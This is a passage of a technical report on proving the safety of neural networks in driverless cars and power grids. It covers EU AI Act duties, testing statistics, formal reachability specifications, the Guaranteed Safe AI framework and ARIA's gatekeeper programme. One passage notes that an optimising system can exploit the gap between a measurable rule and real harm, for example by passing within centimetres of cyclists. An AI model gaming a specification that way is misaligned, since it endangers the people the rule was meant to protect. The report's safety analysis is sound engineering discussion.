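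| Finding the cheapest generator outputs (optimal power flow) | Probably not high-risk | Its purpose is to reduce cost |
| Disconnecting a line to prevent damage | Probably high-risk | It directly protects the equipment |

The systems in the second and third rows are hard to tell apart. Both monitor operating data for signs of trouble and leave the action to a human. Elsewhere in its examples, the European Commission also treats anomaly detection as not high-risk when an operator checks the results and the system only adds information to the decision. But under the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's reading of the guidelines, having a human in the loop does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. A network that classifies grid states as secure or insecure could be high-risk or not, depending on how its provider describes its purpose.

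The draft's treatment of optimal power flow is also odd from an engineer's point of view. It compares one safety component, which recognises overweight objects on bridges, to an emergency button, in that the infrastructure can function without it. A network that sets generator outputs, however, is part of the grid's normal operation. Wrong outputs can overload a line, but the network may be exempt because its everyday purpose is to save money. Even for the imbalance forecasts, the Commission accepts that an error could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but still considers the link too indirect.

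### The duties from December 2027

The high-risk duties, which National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* places in Articles 8 to 27 of the Act, will apply to these systems from 2 December 2027. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A grid operator that trains a network for its own control room is also a provider. Under Article 9, the provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. It must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance.

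Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance with a backup. The Act does not set a figure, so the provider of a security classifier would have to decide whether missing one insecure state in a hundred is appropriate, or one in ten thousand, and whether a missed regional blackout counts the same as a missed local overload. An average accuracy can hide the difference between these two errors. A proof that the network correctly classifies every state in a given range would be strong evidence of robustness.

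The provider also carries out the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements. For AI in critical infrastructure, Article 43 prescribes internal control, meaning that the provider examines its own quality management and technical documentation, then signs a declaration of conformity. An authority decides whether to approve a driverless vehicle, but no outside body takes part in this assessment. Authorities can still inspect the system later, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

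The user of the system also has a duty to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that this oversight is possible, and it specifically mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Providers would normally use harmonised standards to turn words like "appropriate" into testable requirements, since a system that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the Act. These standards are late. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the delay was one reason for the new date, but that legislators fixed the date without tying it to the standards' publication. The duties could therefore start before the standards are ready.

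According to McCann FitzGerald, the Act applies to a system that enters service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This gives operators a reason to install networks before the 2027 date and avoid changing them afterwards. How many networks the Act covers could depend on whether retraining on a new year of data counts as a significant design change.

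### Protection and control equipment

Some grid equipment acts without waiting for a human. A protection relay measures current and voltage, and when it detects a fault, it signals a circuit breaker to open within a fraction of a second. These relays have their own product standards, the IEC 60255 series from the International Electrotechnical Commission.

IEC 61508, from the same body, is a general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. It applies where a failure could injure people or damage property or the environment, as with the device that stops a power-station turbine from spinning too fast. Engineers assign each safety function an integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function that rarely has to act, level 1 requires fewer than one failure in ten demands, and level 4 requires fewer than one in ten thousand.

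The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives little guidance on trained networks. It advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4, and like ISO 26262, it relies on tracing software back to written requirements. It does list formal proof as a way to verify software, and recommends it most strongly at level 4. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses how AI might be used in safety functions but sets no requirements. An engineer who wants to use a neural network near safety equipment will usually find it easier to leave the safety function to a conventional device and operate the network only within the limits that device enforces.

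### What an operator has to show today

An auditor in North America can ask a transmission operator for evidence that it carried out its assessments on time, acted when it exceeded a limit, and had certified staff on shift. NERC's standard TOP-010 also requires a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis behind those assessments. An operator that used a neural network for this analysis would have to choose its own criteria for the quality of the network's results. In the EU, the operator has to show that it simulated the required equipment losses and prepared remedies where the grid would exceed its limits.

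None of this evidence shows how a network will behave on inputs that have not yet occurred. The rules also do not specify how many insecure states a classifier may miss, how an operator should validate a network after retraining, or how long a human must spend checking the network's advice for the check to count as oversight. An operator that wants to rely on a proof would also have to define the property to be proved, starting from the limits it already has to respect.

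## Why testing leaves a gap that proofs are asked to fill

Most of the evidence that manufacturers and grid operators can offer for a neural network's safety comes from tests, simulations and experience in service. This evidence works well for common errors but is much weaker for fatal crashes and regional blackouts, which are so rare that a dangerous network can run for years before causing one.

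### How much driving the EU's criterion needs

The European Commission's indicative criterion of one fatality per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, reflects accident data on buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU. A manufacturer may use a different metric if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to confirm the criterion by driving alone. If fatalities occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

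P(no fatality) = e^(−λT)

For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5% for a system that only just misses the criterion. This requires λT to be at least ln 20, or about 3, so

T ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

A fleet of 1,000 cars driving 12 hours a day covers 4.38 million hours a year, so it needs almost seven years. A thousand cars is a realistic size for an early fleet, since the EU still limits most types of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year.

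The calculation assumes that nobody dies. A single fatality raises the requirement to about 47 million hours, or nearly 11 years for the same fleet. Even a system twice as safe as the criterion could fail the test, because it would average 1.5 fatalities in 30 million hours and have only about a 22% chance of having none.

### Robotaxi data since 2016

*Driving to Safety*, a well-known study from the American research institute RAND (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), estimates that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide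 enough evidence before a public launch, that developers would need new testing methods, and that regulation would have to adapt over time.

Fleets have since grown. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It reports that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, counting crashes regardless of fault. It also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists, and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

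Waymo itself estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies roughly 185 crashes instead of 1,026. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large, but a poorly chosen human benchmark could explain part of it.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, so good results in some cities do not reliably predict results in another. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

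The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Human drivers would have about three fatalities in 270 million miles at roughly the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles. Waymo's 95% figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show how much the risk of death alone has fallen. If the cars average 20 miles per hour, 270 million miles is 13.5 million hours, less than half of what is needed to meet the EU criterion even with no fatality.

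One way around the shortage is to count more frequent events. Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016), soon after the RAND report appeared. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags will still keep many crashes from becoming fatal in a driverless car. He read from RAND's graph that about a million miles is enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human driver. A hundred cars could cover that distance in a year at 10,000 miles each.

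This argument is good as long as deaths stay in proportion to crashes, but they may not. A driverless car could avoid nearly all the minor collisions that distracted drivers have in slow traffic and still very occasionally fail to see a lorry across a fast road. It would then have an unacceptable fatality rate despite an excellent crash rate.

### Retraining, simulation and rare combinations

The calculation above also assumes that the system stays the same for 30 million hours. Developers retrain networks to correct errors and prepare them for new places, and each new version can behave differently. If a company with 1,000 cars installs a new version every three months, each version collects about 1.1 million hours. Even if there are no fatalities in that time, the company can claim with 95% confidence only that the version's fatality rate is below about 27 times the criterion.

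The EU regulation requires the car to record which software was present at every logged event, so the versions can at least be told apart. But to add their hours together, the manufacturer needs a separate argument that each new version is no more dangerous than the last. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that most testing methods assume a fixed network, and they call for efficient ways to retest networks that keep changing.

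A new version also needs a new proof, but for networks as small as those of Cheng and colleagues, the proof takes seconds or hours instead of years. Rueß and Burton consider it unclear how to produce new proofs efficiently for networks that learn continuously.

Simulation can supply enough driving hours. Ten thousand computers that simulate driving at normal speed produce 30 million hours in 125 days, and engineers can repeat the exercise for every version. But this measures the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate on the road. Engineers can compare simulated braking distances with real measurements fairly quickly. To check the simulated rate of fatal crashes directly, they would need to measure the real rate, which would again require 30 million hours on the road.

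The EU regulation deals with part of this problem. Manufacturers must support the assumptions in their scenarios with evidence, such as accident data and recordings of real driving. For critical scenarios, they should also choose values beyond those in documented databases. A simulator that only replays known behaviour cannot show how the car responds to anything else.

Some failures happen only when several unusual conditions occur at once. Rueß and Burton cite a fatal crash in which a Tesla with its driver-assistance system on hit a lorry. They attribute the crash to a very rare combination of four factors: a white lorry, a brightly lit sky behind it, the lorry's height and its angle to the car.

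As a hypothetical example, if each of the four factors is present in one of every hundred encounters with a crossing lorry, and the factors are independent, all four coincide in one encounter in 100 million. A car that meets ten crossing lorries an hour would meet this combination once in ten million hours. If the combination is always fatal, it alone uses up the entire EU allowance, yet a fleet could easily drive for several years without encountering it.

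Engineers can look for such combinations deliberately. They might describe each scenario by 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as rain, darkness or a lorry ahead. This gives 1,048,576 complete combinations, too many to run on a test track. Rueß and Burton describe an approach that needs fewer tests because it covers every combination of only a few attributes at a time. For pairs of attributes, there are 760 combinations of answers, and a single test covers 190 of them. But a set of tests that covers every pair can miss a failure that needs four conditions, and there are 77,520 combinations for groups of four. Each attribute also covers a range of cases, since "a lorry ahead" can mean a lorry of any height or colour, at any angle.

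The amount of driving is a poor measure of the variety of situations a fleet has encountered. In Rueß and Burton's example, five hours on a highway in Alaska add less variety than five hours in the traffic around the Gate of India. They see no clear way to determine when a collection of scenarios is large enough. Programs that search for inputs on which a network fails can find them quickly, but a search that finds none usually gives no level of confidence that none exist.

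### Outages on a grid

Grid operators have even less direct evidence, because they run their grids to avoid dangerous states. Under the N-1 criterion, they adjust generator outputs in advance so that no single failure would cause an overload. Their records therefore contain many thousands of hours of secure operation and very few collapses. If one recorded state in 10,000 is insecure, a useless classifier that labels every state secure is right 99.99% of the time.

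Waiting for more data would not work. To show with 95% confidence that a region suffers a major blackout less than once in 50 years, an operator would need about 150 years without one, and the grid would not stay the same for that long. New lines, wind farms and data centres change how a disturbance spreads, so even a detailed record of the 2003 blackout describes a grid that has since changed.

Operators and researchers fill the gap with simulated outages. Consider a grid with 5,000 lines, generators and transformers, and a simulation that takes one second:

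| Elements lost at once | Number of combinations | Time to simulate all of them |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5,000 | 83 minutes |
| Two | About 12.5 million | 145 days |
| Three | About 20.8 billion | 660 years |

With enough computers, an operator can simulate every single outage within minutes. But those simulations cover only one operating state, with one pattern of demand, wind and sunshine. These quantities vary continuously, so the number of possible states is unlimited. When several components fail, the order and timing also matter, because operators may have time to adjust the grid between failures.

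Random sampling can easily miss rare failures. If ten of the 20.8 billion triple outages lead to a collapse, a million random draws have about one chance in 2,000 of including any of them. In practice, engineers concentrate on outages that are likely to happen together, such as those of lines that share a row of towers. That is sensible, but it requires them to know the likely causes in advance.

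A proof can cover a continuous range at once, such as every level of demand between two limits, but it does not reduce the number of outage combinations. For grids, the most obvious use for a proof is therefore to cover all the operating states in a stated range for each outage on a manageable list.

### How strongly standards recommend formal methods

Engineers faced the same problem with conventional software long before cars used neural networks. For a safety function that works continuously, the highest integrity level in IEC 61508 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Confirming this by testing alone would take about 300 million failure-free hours. IEC 61508 therefore also recommends methods for developing and checking the software at each level, as does ISO 26262.

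| Standard and method | Level 1 or A | Level 2 or B | Level 3 or C | Level 4 or D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010): formal proof in software verification | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| ISO 26262 (2018): formal verification of software units | No recommendation | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended |

The safety scales in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 run in the same direction, but their levels are not equivalent. "Highly recommended" is the strongest grade for a method, and under IEC 61508 a company that leaves out a method with that grade should explain why and agree this with its assessor. ISO 26262 never gives formal verification that grade, but it highly recommends requirements-based tests at every level.

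Part 2 of the more recent standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) deals directly with neural networks and distinguishes between demonstrating robustness and proving it. Statistics can demonstrate that a network maintains its performance as conditions vary, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis. The standard treats formal methods as a complement to other evidence and notes that they can be difficult to apply to large networks.

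It sets out a procedure in three steps. The engineer describes the system in a mathematical model, states the requirement in mathematics, and applies a formal method. The standard groups the requirements under four properties:

- Stability: the output stays the same when the input changes within a given set, so that a car in a slightly rotated image is still classified as a car.
- Sensitivity: the output varies by no more than a stated amount.
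- Relevance: the inputs that influence the output most are the ones that should, such as the wheels when a network identifies a vehicle.
- Reachability: a system controlled by the network cannot get into a set of failure states, or does get into a set of goal states.

Only reachability accounts for how the network and its surroundings interact over time, and checking it requires a model of the environment. ISO/IEC gives the example of an aircraft system that must never reach a collision. Properties of a single output are easier to check but provide less evidence of safety.

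The standard also distinguishes local properties from global ones. A local property concerns inputs close to one example, such as all rotations of a particular photograph by up to five degrees. A proof of that property covers only those variations of that photograph. A global property holds for every permitted input, but engineers can state it meaningfully only if they know which input values are valid. Many grid networks have an advantage here because their inputs are physical quantities such as demand and generator output. ISO/IEC 24029-2 does not require formal methods or set a level of robustness that a car or a grid must reach.

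### What researchers and grid operators ask for

Researchers want more than the standards require. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) collects criteria from the literature on safety-critical AI. One is that developers should analyse and validate algorithms with formal verification before use, or validate them statistically where the system is too large for that. Others include measuring the uncertainty of a network's decisions and monitoring the system in operation.

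In the same paper, Bensalem and colleagues judge that existing work cannot achieve provable guarantees. Engineers can hope that conventional safety-critical software is free of faults. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for neural networks, because failures are too easy to find. They propose to aim for provable statistical guarantees, meaning a proven bound on how often the system fails. In their procedure, engineers first search for failures and for decisions that make no sense to a human, and start formal verification only if both searches find nothing. This order saves work because a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim.

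Grid operators ask for something less specific than mathematical proofs. Joint projects such as SAFERai.power aim at general risk assessment, and the demand for proofs about neural networks in grid operation seems to come mainly from researchers.

### The case for relying on tests

Kalra and Paddock showed that a developer cannot collect enough miles before launch. A developer that starts with a few cars, a small area and low speeds can collect them after launch, once its fleet is large. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At an average of 20 miles per hour, this is 200,000 hours a week, enough to reach 30 million hours in just under three years.

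A good record over that many hours would be strong evidence for that fleet, but it would not transfer easily. A new company would have to expose the public to a system with an unknown fatality rate while it builds its own driving record. A grid operator has no fleet, but it can run a neural network alongside its existing tools without acting on the results. This is safe and reveals common errors, but most of the data will come from ordinary days.

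Regulators also accept safety cases without proofs. Under the EU regulation, the remaining risk counts as acceptable for entry into service once documents, spot checks and tests have satisfied the approval authority. The manufacturer stays responsible for safety over the system's lifetime. A manufacturer with limited money may reduce risk more by adding a second type of sensor than by proving a narrow property of one network.

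A proof can do harm if it makes people trust an inaccurate mathematical model. Rueß and Burton note that verification usually works on a mathematical description of the network and may overlook defects in the version that runs in the car. For instance, the proof may use exact numbers while the car's computer rounds them. Errors in the description of the surroundings can be far larger. Suppose a proof that a car always stops in time assumes that its radar measures distances to within half a metre. If the error in heavy rain is three metres, the car may hit the vehicle in front despite the proof. A few braking tests in the rain could reveal the mistake, because they use the real radar.

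## The parts of a specification that says a scenario is unreachable

A proof about a car or a power grid starts from a formal specification, a mathematical requirement that every behaviour of the system either meets or breaks. Someone told only that a car is "proven safe" cannot tell which cases, such as wet roads, the specification leaves out.

### A car that has to stop

A car travels at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) towards a standing obstacle. A neural network reads the distance to the obstacle every 0.5 seconds and orders full braking once the reading is 50 metres or less. In the worst case, the car passes the 50-metre mark just after a reading, so it holds its speed for a whole control cycle of 0.5 seconds before it brakes. If the brakes slow it by 6 metres per second squared, it needs

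20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

and stops 6.7 metres short of the obstacle. On a wet road, where the same brakes might achieve only 3 metres per second squared, it needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 3) = 10 + 66.7 = 76.7 metres

and hits the obstacle after almost three seconds, still travelling at about 46 kilometres per hour.

The claim "no collision from 50 metres" is therefore true on the dry road and false on the wet one, for the same car and network. To prove it, the engineer has to add an assumption about braking. "The road is dry" would work, but it is vague and stricter than necessary. At a braking rate of a, the car needs 10 + 200/a metres to stop, which is less than 50 whenever a is greater than 5. The engineer can therefore assume that the brakes achieve more than 5 metres per second squared, whatever the weather. The engineer could instead allow wet roads and lower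 the speed. At 15 metres per second with the weaker braking, the car needs 45 metres to stop.

### The formal definition

Every claim of this kind has the same parts. If time advances in steps numbered k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, three equations describe the system:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

y(k) = h(x(k), v(k))

u(k) = N(y(k))

Here x is the state, such as the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. The network N receives an observation y, which may contain a measurement error v, and outputs a command u. The function f gives the next state. That state also depends on w, which stands for everything outside the network's control, such as the grip of the road and the actions of other drivers.

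| Part | Symbol | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | X₀ | Distance of 50 metres or more, speed of 20 metres per second |
| Model of the dynamics | f | The car holds its speed or brakes, on a flat road |
| Permitted disturbances and behaviour of others | W | Braking of at least 6 metres per second squared; the obstacle stands still |
| Observation | h, with errors from V | The exact distance to the obstacle |
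| Network | N | Orders full braking at a reading of 50 metres or less |
| Unsafe set | U | Distance of zero or less |
| Time horizon | T | Until the car stands still |

The reachable set at step k, written R(k), contains every state that the equations can produce from a starting state in X₀, with disturbances from W and measurement errors from V. The scenario is unreachable if

R(k) ∩ U = ∅ for every k from 0 to T

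so that, as with the bathtub, the two sets never have a state in common.

The model can miss a collision that happens between time steps. A car at 20 metres per second moves 10 metres in half a second. If U contained only a distance of exactly zero, the modelled car could jump from 4 metres before the obstacle to 6 metres past it without entering U. The table therefore defines U as all distances of zero or less. This is not enough for an obstacle that moves out of the way again, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, so in that case the proof also has to cover the time between steps.

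### How an omission makes a correct proof useless

The dry-road claim leaves a margin of 6.7 metres, which an omission in any part of the specification can use up:

| Part | What the engineer left out | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | Obstacles that first appear at less than 50 metres | A pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, and the car cannot stop in time |
| Dynamics | Slopes | On a 12% descent the braking rate falls to about 4.8 metres per second squared, and the car needs almost 52 metres |
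| Behaviour of others | Obstacles that move | A vehicle rolls towards the car at 2 metres per second and covers 7.7 metres before the car has stopped |
| Observation | Measurement errors | The readings are 7 metres too long, so the network does not react until the obstacle is 43 metres away |
| Network | Later versions | A retrained network brakes at 40 metres instead of 50 |
| Unsafe set | Collisions from behind | A lorry that is following too closely hits the braking car |

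### Time limits, probabilities and deadlines

The time horizon can also be too short. On the wet road, the car covers only 44 metres in the first 2.5 seconds. A verifier could correctly prove that it hits nothing in that time, even though it crashes less than half a second later. In the braking example, the engineer can avoid this by extending the horizon until the car stops.

Grid operation has no natural end, so a claim about it may have to hold for unlimited time. Since the verifier cannot check endless steps one by one, it can look instead for an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If an invariant contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the system can never reach an unsafe state. For a car, a candidate is the set of states from which it can still stop before the nearest obstacle.

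Some specifications allow a small probability of failure, p. The claim is then that the probability of entering U within the time horizon is at most p. To calculate it, engineers need to know how often each disturbance occurs. They may have good data on how often roads are wet but little on how often a driver swerves without warning. They can combine the two by treating the wet road as random and letting the other driver do anything within stated limits. The claim becomes

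P(the system enters U by time T) ≤ p for every permitted behaviour of others

The EU's indicative figure of one fatality per ten million hours resembles such a limit, but U usually contains collisions, so to apply the figure the manufacturer must also estimate how many of those collisions would be fatal.

Many grid requirements include a deadline. Engineers can write them in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for quantities that vary over time. Its two most important operators are "always", which means at every moment in an interval, and "eventually", which means at some moment in it. The braking claim is

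always[0, T] (distance > 0)

NERC's 30-minute deadline for returning to certain limits is an example. For the flow on one line, a first attempt at this rule is

always (flow > limit → eventually[0, 30 min] (flow ≤ limit))

The arrow means "if this, then that". But a line would satisfy the formula if its flow dipped below the limit for one second every 29 minutes and exceeded it the rest of the time, and it could overheat. A stricter version requires the flow to stay within the limit for a while:

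always (flow > limit → eventually[0, 30 min] always[0, 10 min] (flow ≤ limit))

The ten minutes are an invented figure. An engineer would have to derive the real one from how fast the line cools.

STL can also measure the margin by which a behaviour meets a requirement. For the braking claim, the margin is the smallest distance that occurs, which is 6.7 metres on the dry road. If the margin is negative, the behaviour breaks the requirement.

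Adding a clock to the state turns a deadline into an ordinary unsafe set. For the simple version of the grid rule, the clock starts when the flow exceeds the limit and resets to zero when the flow falls back within the limit. The unsafe set then contains all states where the clock shows more than 30 minutes.

### Physics, assumptions or the network

A scenario can be unreachable because it is physically impossible, because an assumption excludes it, or because the network's actions prevent it. The proof is evidence of the network's quality only in the last case.

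A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can accelerate by at most 4 metres per second squared covers no more than 48 metres in two seconds. The claim that it won't hit an obstacle 50 metres away in that time is therefore true even if the network commands full acceleration.

Assumptions can also make a weak claim look impressive. Suppose a manufacturer proves that its car never hits a pedestrian on a motorway, but W contains no pedestrians because the law bans them from motorways. The proof would succeed even for a network that cannot recognise people, and it would give no protection to a driver who has broken down and is walking along the hard shoulder.

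An engineer can find out which reason applies by replacing the network with arbitrary commands, so that the car may accelerate, brake or steer in any way its hardware allows. If the unsafe set is still unreachable, the claim does not depend on the network. In the braking example, arbitrary commands lead to a collision, so the claim depends on the network. The engineer can then remove the assumptions one at a time to see which ones the claim also depends on.

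If the car has a conventional emergency brake that overrides the network, the claim could hold whatever the network commands, because the brake prevents the collision. This may be an excellent design, but the manufacturer needs evidence that the brake works, and the proof doesn't justify trusting the network without the brake.

### Conditions for a usable specification

The assumptions must be satisfiable, meaning that at least one behaviour meets all of them. Suppose one engineer assumes that the brakes achieve a deceleration of at least 6 metres per second squared, and a colleague adds an assumption that the friction coefficient is at most 0.5, to include wet roads. On a flat road, that much friction allows at most 0.5 × 9.8 = 4.9 metres per second squared. No car can meet both assumptions, so the reachable set is empty. The verifier then confirms that no collision can happen, because an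 empty set contains no collision states.

Logicians call such a proof vacuous. The same assumptions would also prove that the car can stop within one metre. Engineers can therefore run the verifier on an obviously false claim and, if the proof succeeds, look for a contradiction in the assumptions. They can also have it produce an example of behaviour that meets all the assumptions. A single requirement can also hold vacuously. For example, a network that never reports an obstacle satisfies the rule "whenever the network reports an obstacle, the car brakes".

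The assumptions should also be checkable in operation. A car cannot measure its maximum braking rate without braking hard, but it can estimate the road's grip from rain, temperature and wheel slip. Assumptions about other drivers are harder to check. If a proof assumes that the car in front brakes no harder than 8 metres per second squared, a sensor can detect harder braking only once it has begun, which may be too late. The engineer therefore needs either a limit that other cars can hardly exceed or data on how often they exceed the assumed one.

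Engineers can judge whether the unsafe set is complete by comparing it with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system can cause harm. Each hazard should correspond to part of the unsafe set or to other evidence in the safety case. For the braking car, the analysis would include collisions from behind, injuries to unbelted passengers, and stopping on a level crossing. Adding these hazards to the unsafe set can make the claim impossible to prove, because braking hard enough to avoid the obstacle may cause a lorry behind to hit the car. The engineers then have to assume a minimum distance to the lorry or decide which collision is more important to avoid.

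No network can avoid every collision, and the specification should list the cases it leaves out. Even with no delay, the car in the example needs 33.3 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out closer than that, braking cannot prevent the collision, although swerving might. If the pedestrian steps out between 33.3 and 43.3 metres away, a faster control cycle could prevent it. An authority might accept the cases below 33.3 metres as unavoidable and ask the manufacturer to shorten the cycle because of the others. If the starting set begins at 50 metres and the specification doesn't list the excluded cases, the authority won't see either group.

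Finally, the specification has to state its units. If an engineer enters 20, meaning metres per second, and the software treats it as kilometres per hour, the calculated stopping distance is about 5 metres instead of 43. The specification also has to identify the exact network parameter file and the version of the vehicle model.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a general scheme for such claims. It focuses on AI that may one day be more capable than humans, but one of its eight examples is an automated driving system. The scheme has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the braking example,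 the world model contains the dynamics, the disturbances and the observation, and the safety specification contains the unsafe set and the time horizon.

A system counts as "guaranteed safe" under their definition if it meets three criteria:

- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure.
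- The world model covers all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from Level 0, where assumptions exist only implicitly in the training data, to Level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world and needs no model. Level 1 covers black-box simulators, Level 3 covers models that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 covers models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics. They place models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5. That seems too high, since the braking model above is handwritten but fits Level 3 better because it includes a braking rate that somebody has to measure.

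The scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. Handwritten specifications of limited properties, such as the braking claim, are at Level 3, and a Level 7 specification would encode everything humans might want in every context. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees require at least Level 8. A proof reaches Level 9, or Level 10 if humans can read and check it. However, their definition of "guaranteed safe" covers more than formal verification, because it also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computing time. Such guarantees may give no usable figure for a car that has to go into service on a certain date.

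Human behaviour is a problem for any world model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of humans can be both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest describing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check the specification for each, as with the set W in the definition above. The set is then hard to choose. If it allows pedestrians to do anything, a car on a street with a pavement can guarantee safety only at very low speed, but if it is too narrow, the proof does not cover the people most likely to get hurt.

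For driving, they recommend a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority, which could settle the conflict between the obstacle ahead and the lorry behind. The driving system would have to satisfy the full rulebook in specified scenarios and a smaller set of core rules everywhere else. Runtime monitors would check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions than the main system would take over and bring the car to a safe state, because switching off the controller of a moving car would itself be dangerous.

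They also point out that safety can be easier to define for a whole vehicle than for its parts. An engineer can define a collision between a car and a person without defining what a person looks like in an image.

### Objections to the framework

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each time step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With half-second steps, an hour of driving has 7,200 steps, so an ε of one in a million still allows a failure probability of about 0.7% per hour. Reducing that to one in ten million per hour, the EU's criterion, requires an ε of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. This calculation is pessimistic because it counts every model error as a failure, and most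 errors would not cause a crash, but no manufacturer can measure a traffic model's reliability to eleven decimal places.

They also reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably must have an accurate model of the world, so such a model must be possible. This may apply to the powerful systems they worry about, but a car can be dangerous even if its model of the world is poor. Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. For example, a million safe test miles are weaker evidence if human drivers later become more aggressive around driverless cars. That is true, but a road test still has the advantage of taking place on real roads.

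Another objection is that engineers often have to replace a vague concept such as "harm" with something they can measure, and a system that optimises its behaviour can exploit the difference. If the only rule is that a car must not touch cyclists, the quickest permitted route may pass within five centimetres of them. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is a serious problem, but note that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases in which two candidates differ.

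They also concede that formal guarantees take a lot of expert work, even for simple properties of ordinary software. They hope that AI will do much of this work and that each new system will need less of it, because developers can reuse specifications and methods. For cars, reuse is plausible for the specification, since the definition of a collision stays the same when a company retrains its network, but not for the proof.

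### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple was also the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, describes the original plan. Researchers would build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses a world model and safety specifications to check the behaviour of other AI systems. ARIA hoped that an operator in a safety-critical field would be using the result by 2028.

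ARIA's call offered £5.4 million to about ten teams to draft models and specifications by hand for increasingly difficult test problems. A second phase, with more than £8 million, would support two to four teams in developing products. Suitable fields had to be scientifically understood and not too sensitive to small differences in starting conditions, with an existing method of prediction or control for comparison. Power grids fit these criteria better than road traffic because the physics of power flow is well known, unlike the behaviour of pedestrians. ARIA's examples included balancing supply and demand in real time and keeping grid models up to date as homes install solar panels. The transport examples included railway signals and bus routing but not self-driving cars.

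ARIA nevertheless funded projects in both areas. The energy project, SAGEflex, dealt with the millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries that will connect to Great Britain's grid. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) explains that controlling so many devices centrally would be too complex. The researchers planned to use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many devices learn by trial and error to make local decisions that work well together. According to the university, the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting this technique. The researchers set out to develop rigorous safety specifications, test problems and a software platform. The project ran from February 2025 to May 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*.

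The specification has to cover the devices together because the unsafe set depends on their total power draw. For example, 100 car chargers that each stay within their own limit of 7 kilowatts can still draw 700 kilowatts at once and overload a 500-kilowatt transformer. A separate proof for each charger would not rule out this overload.

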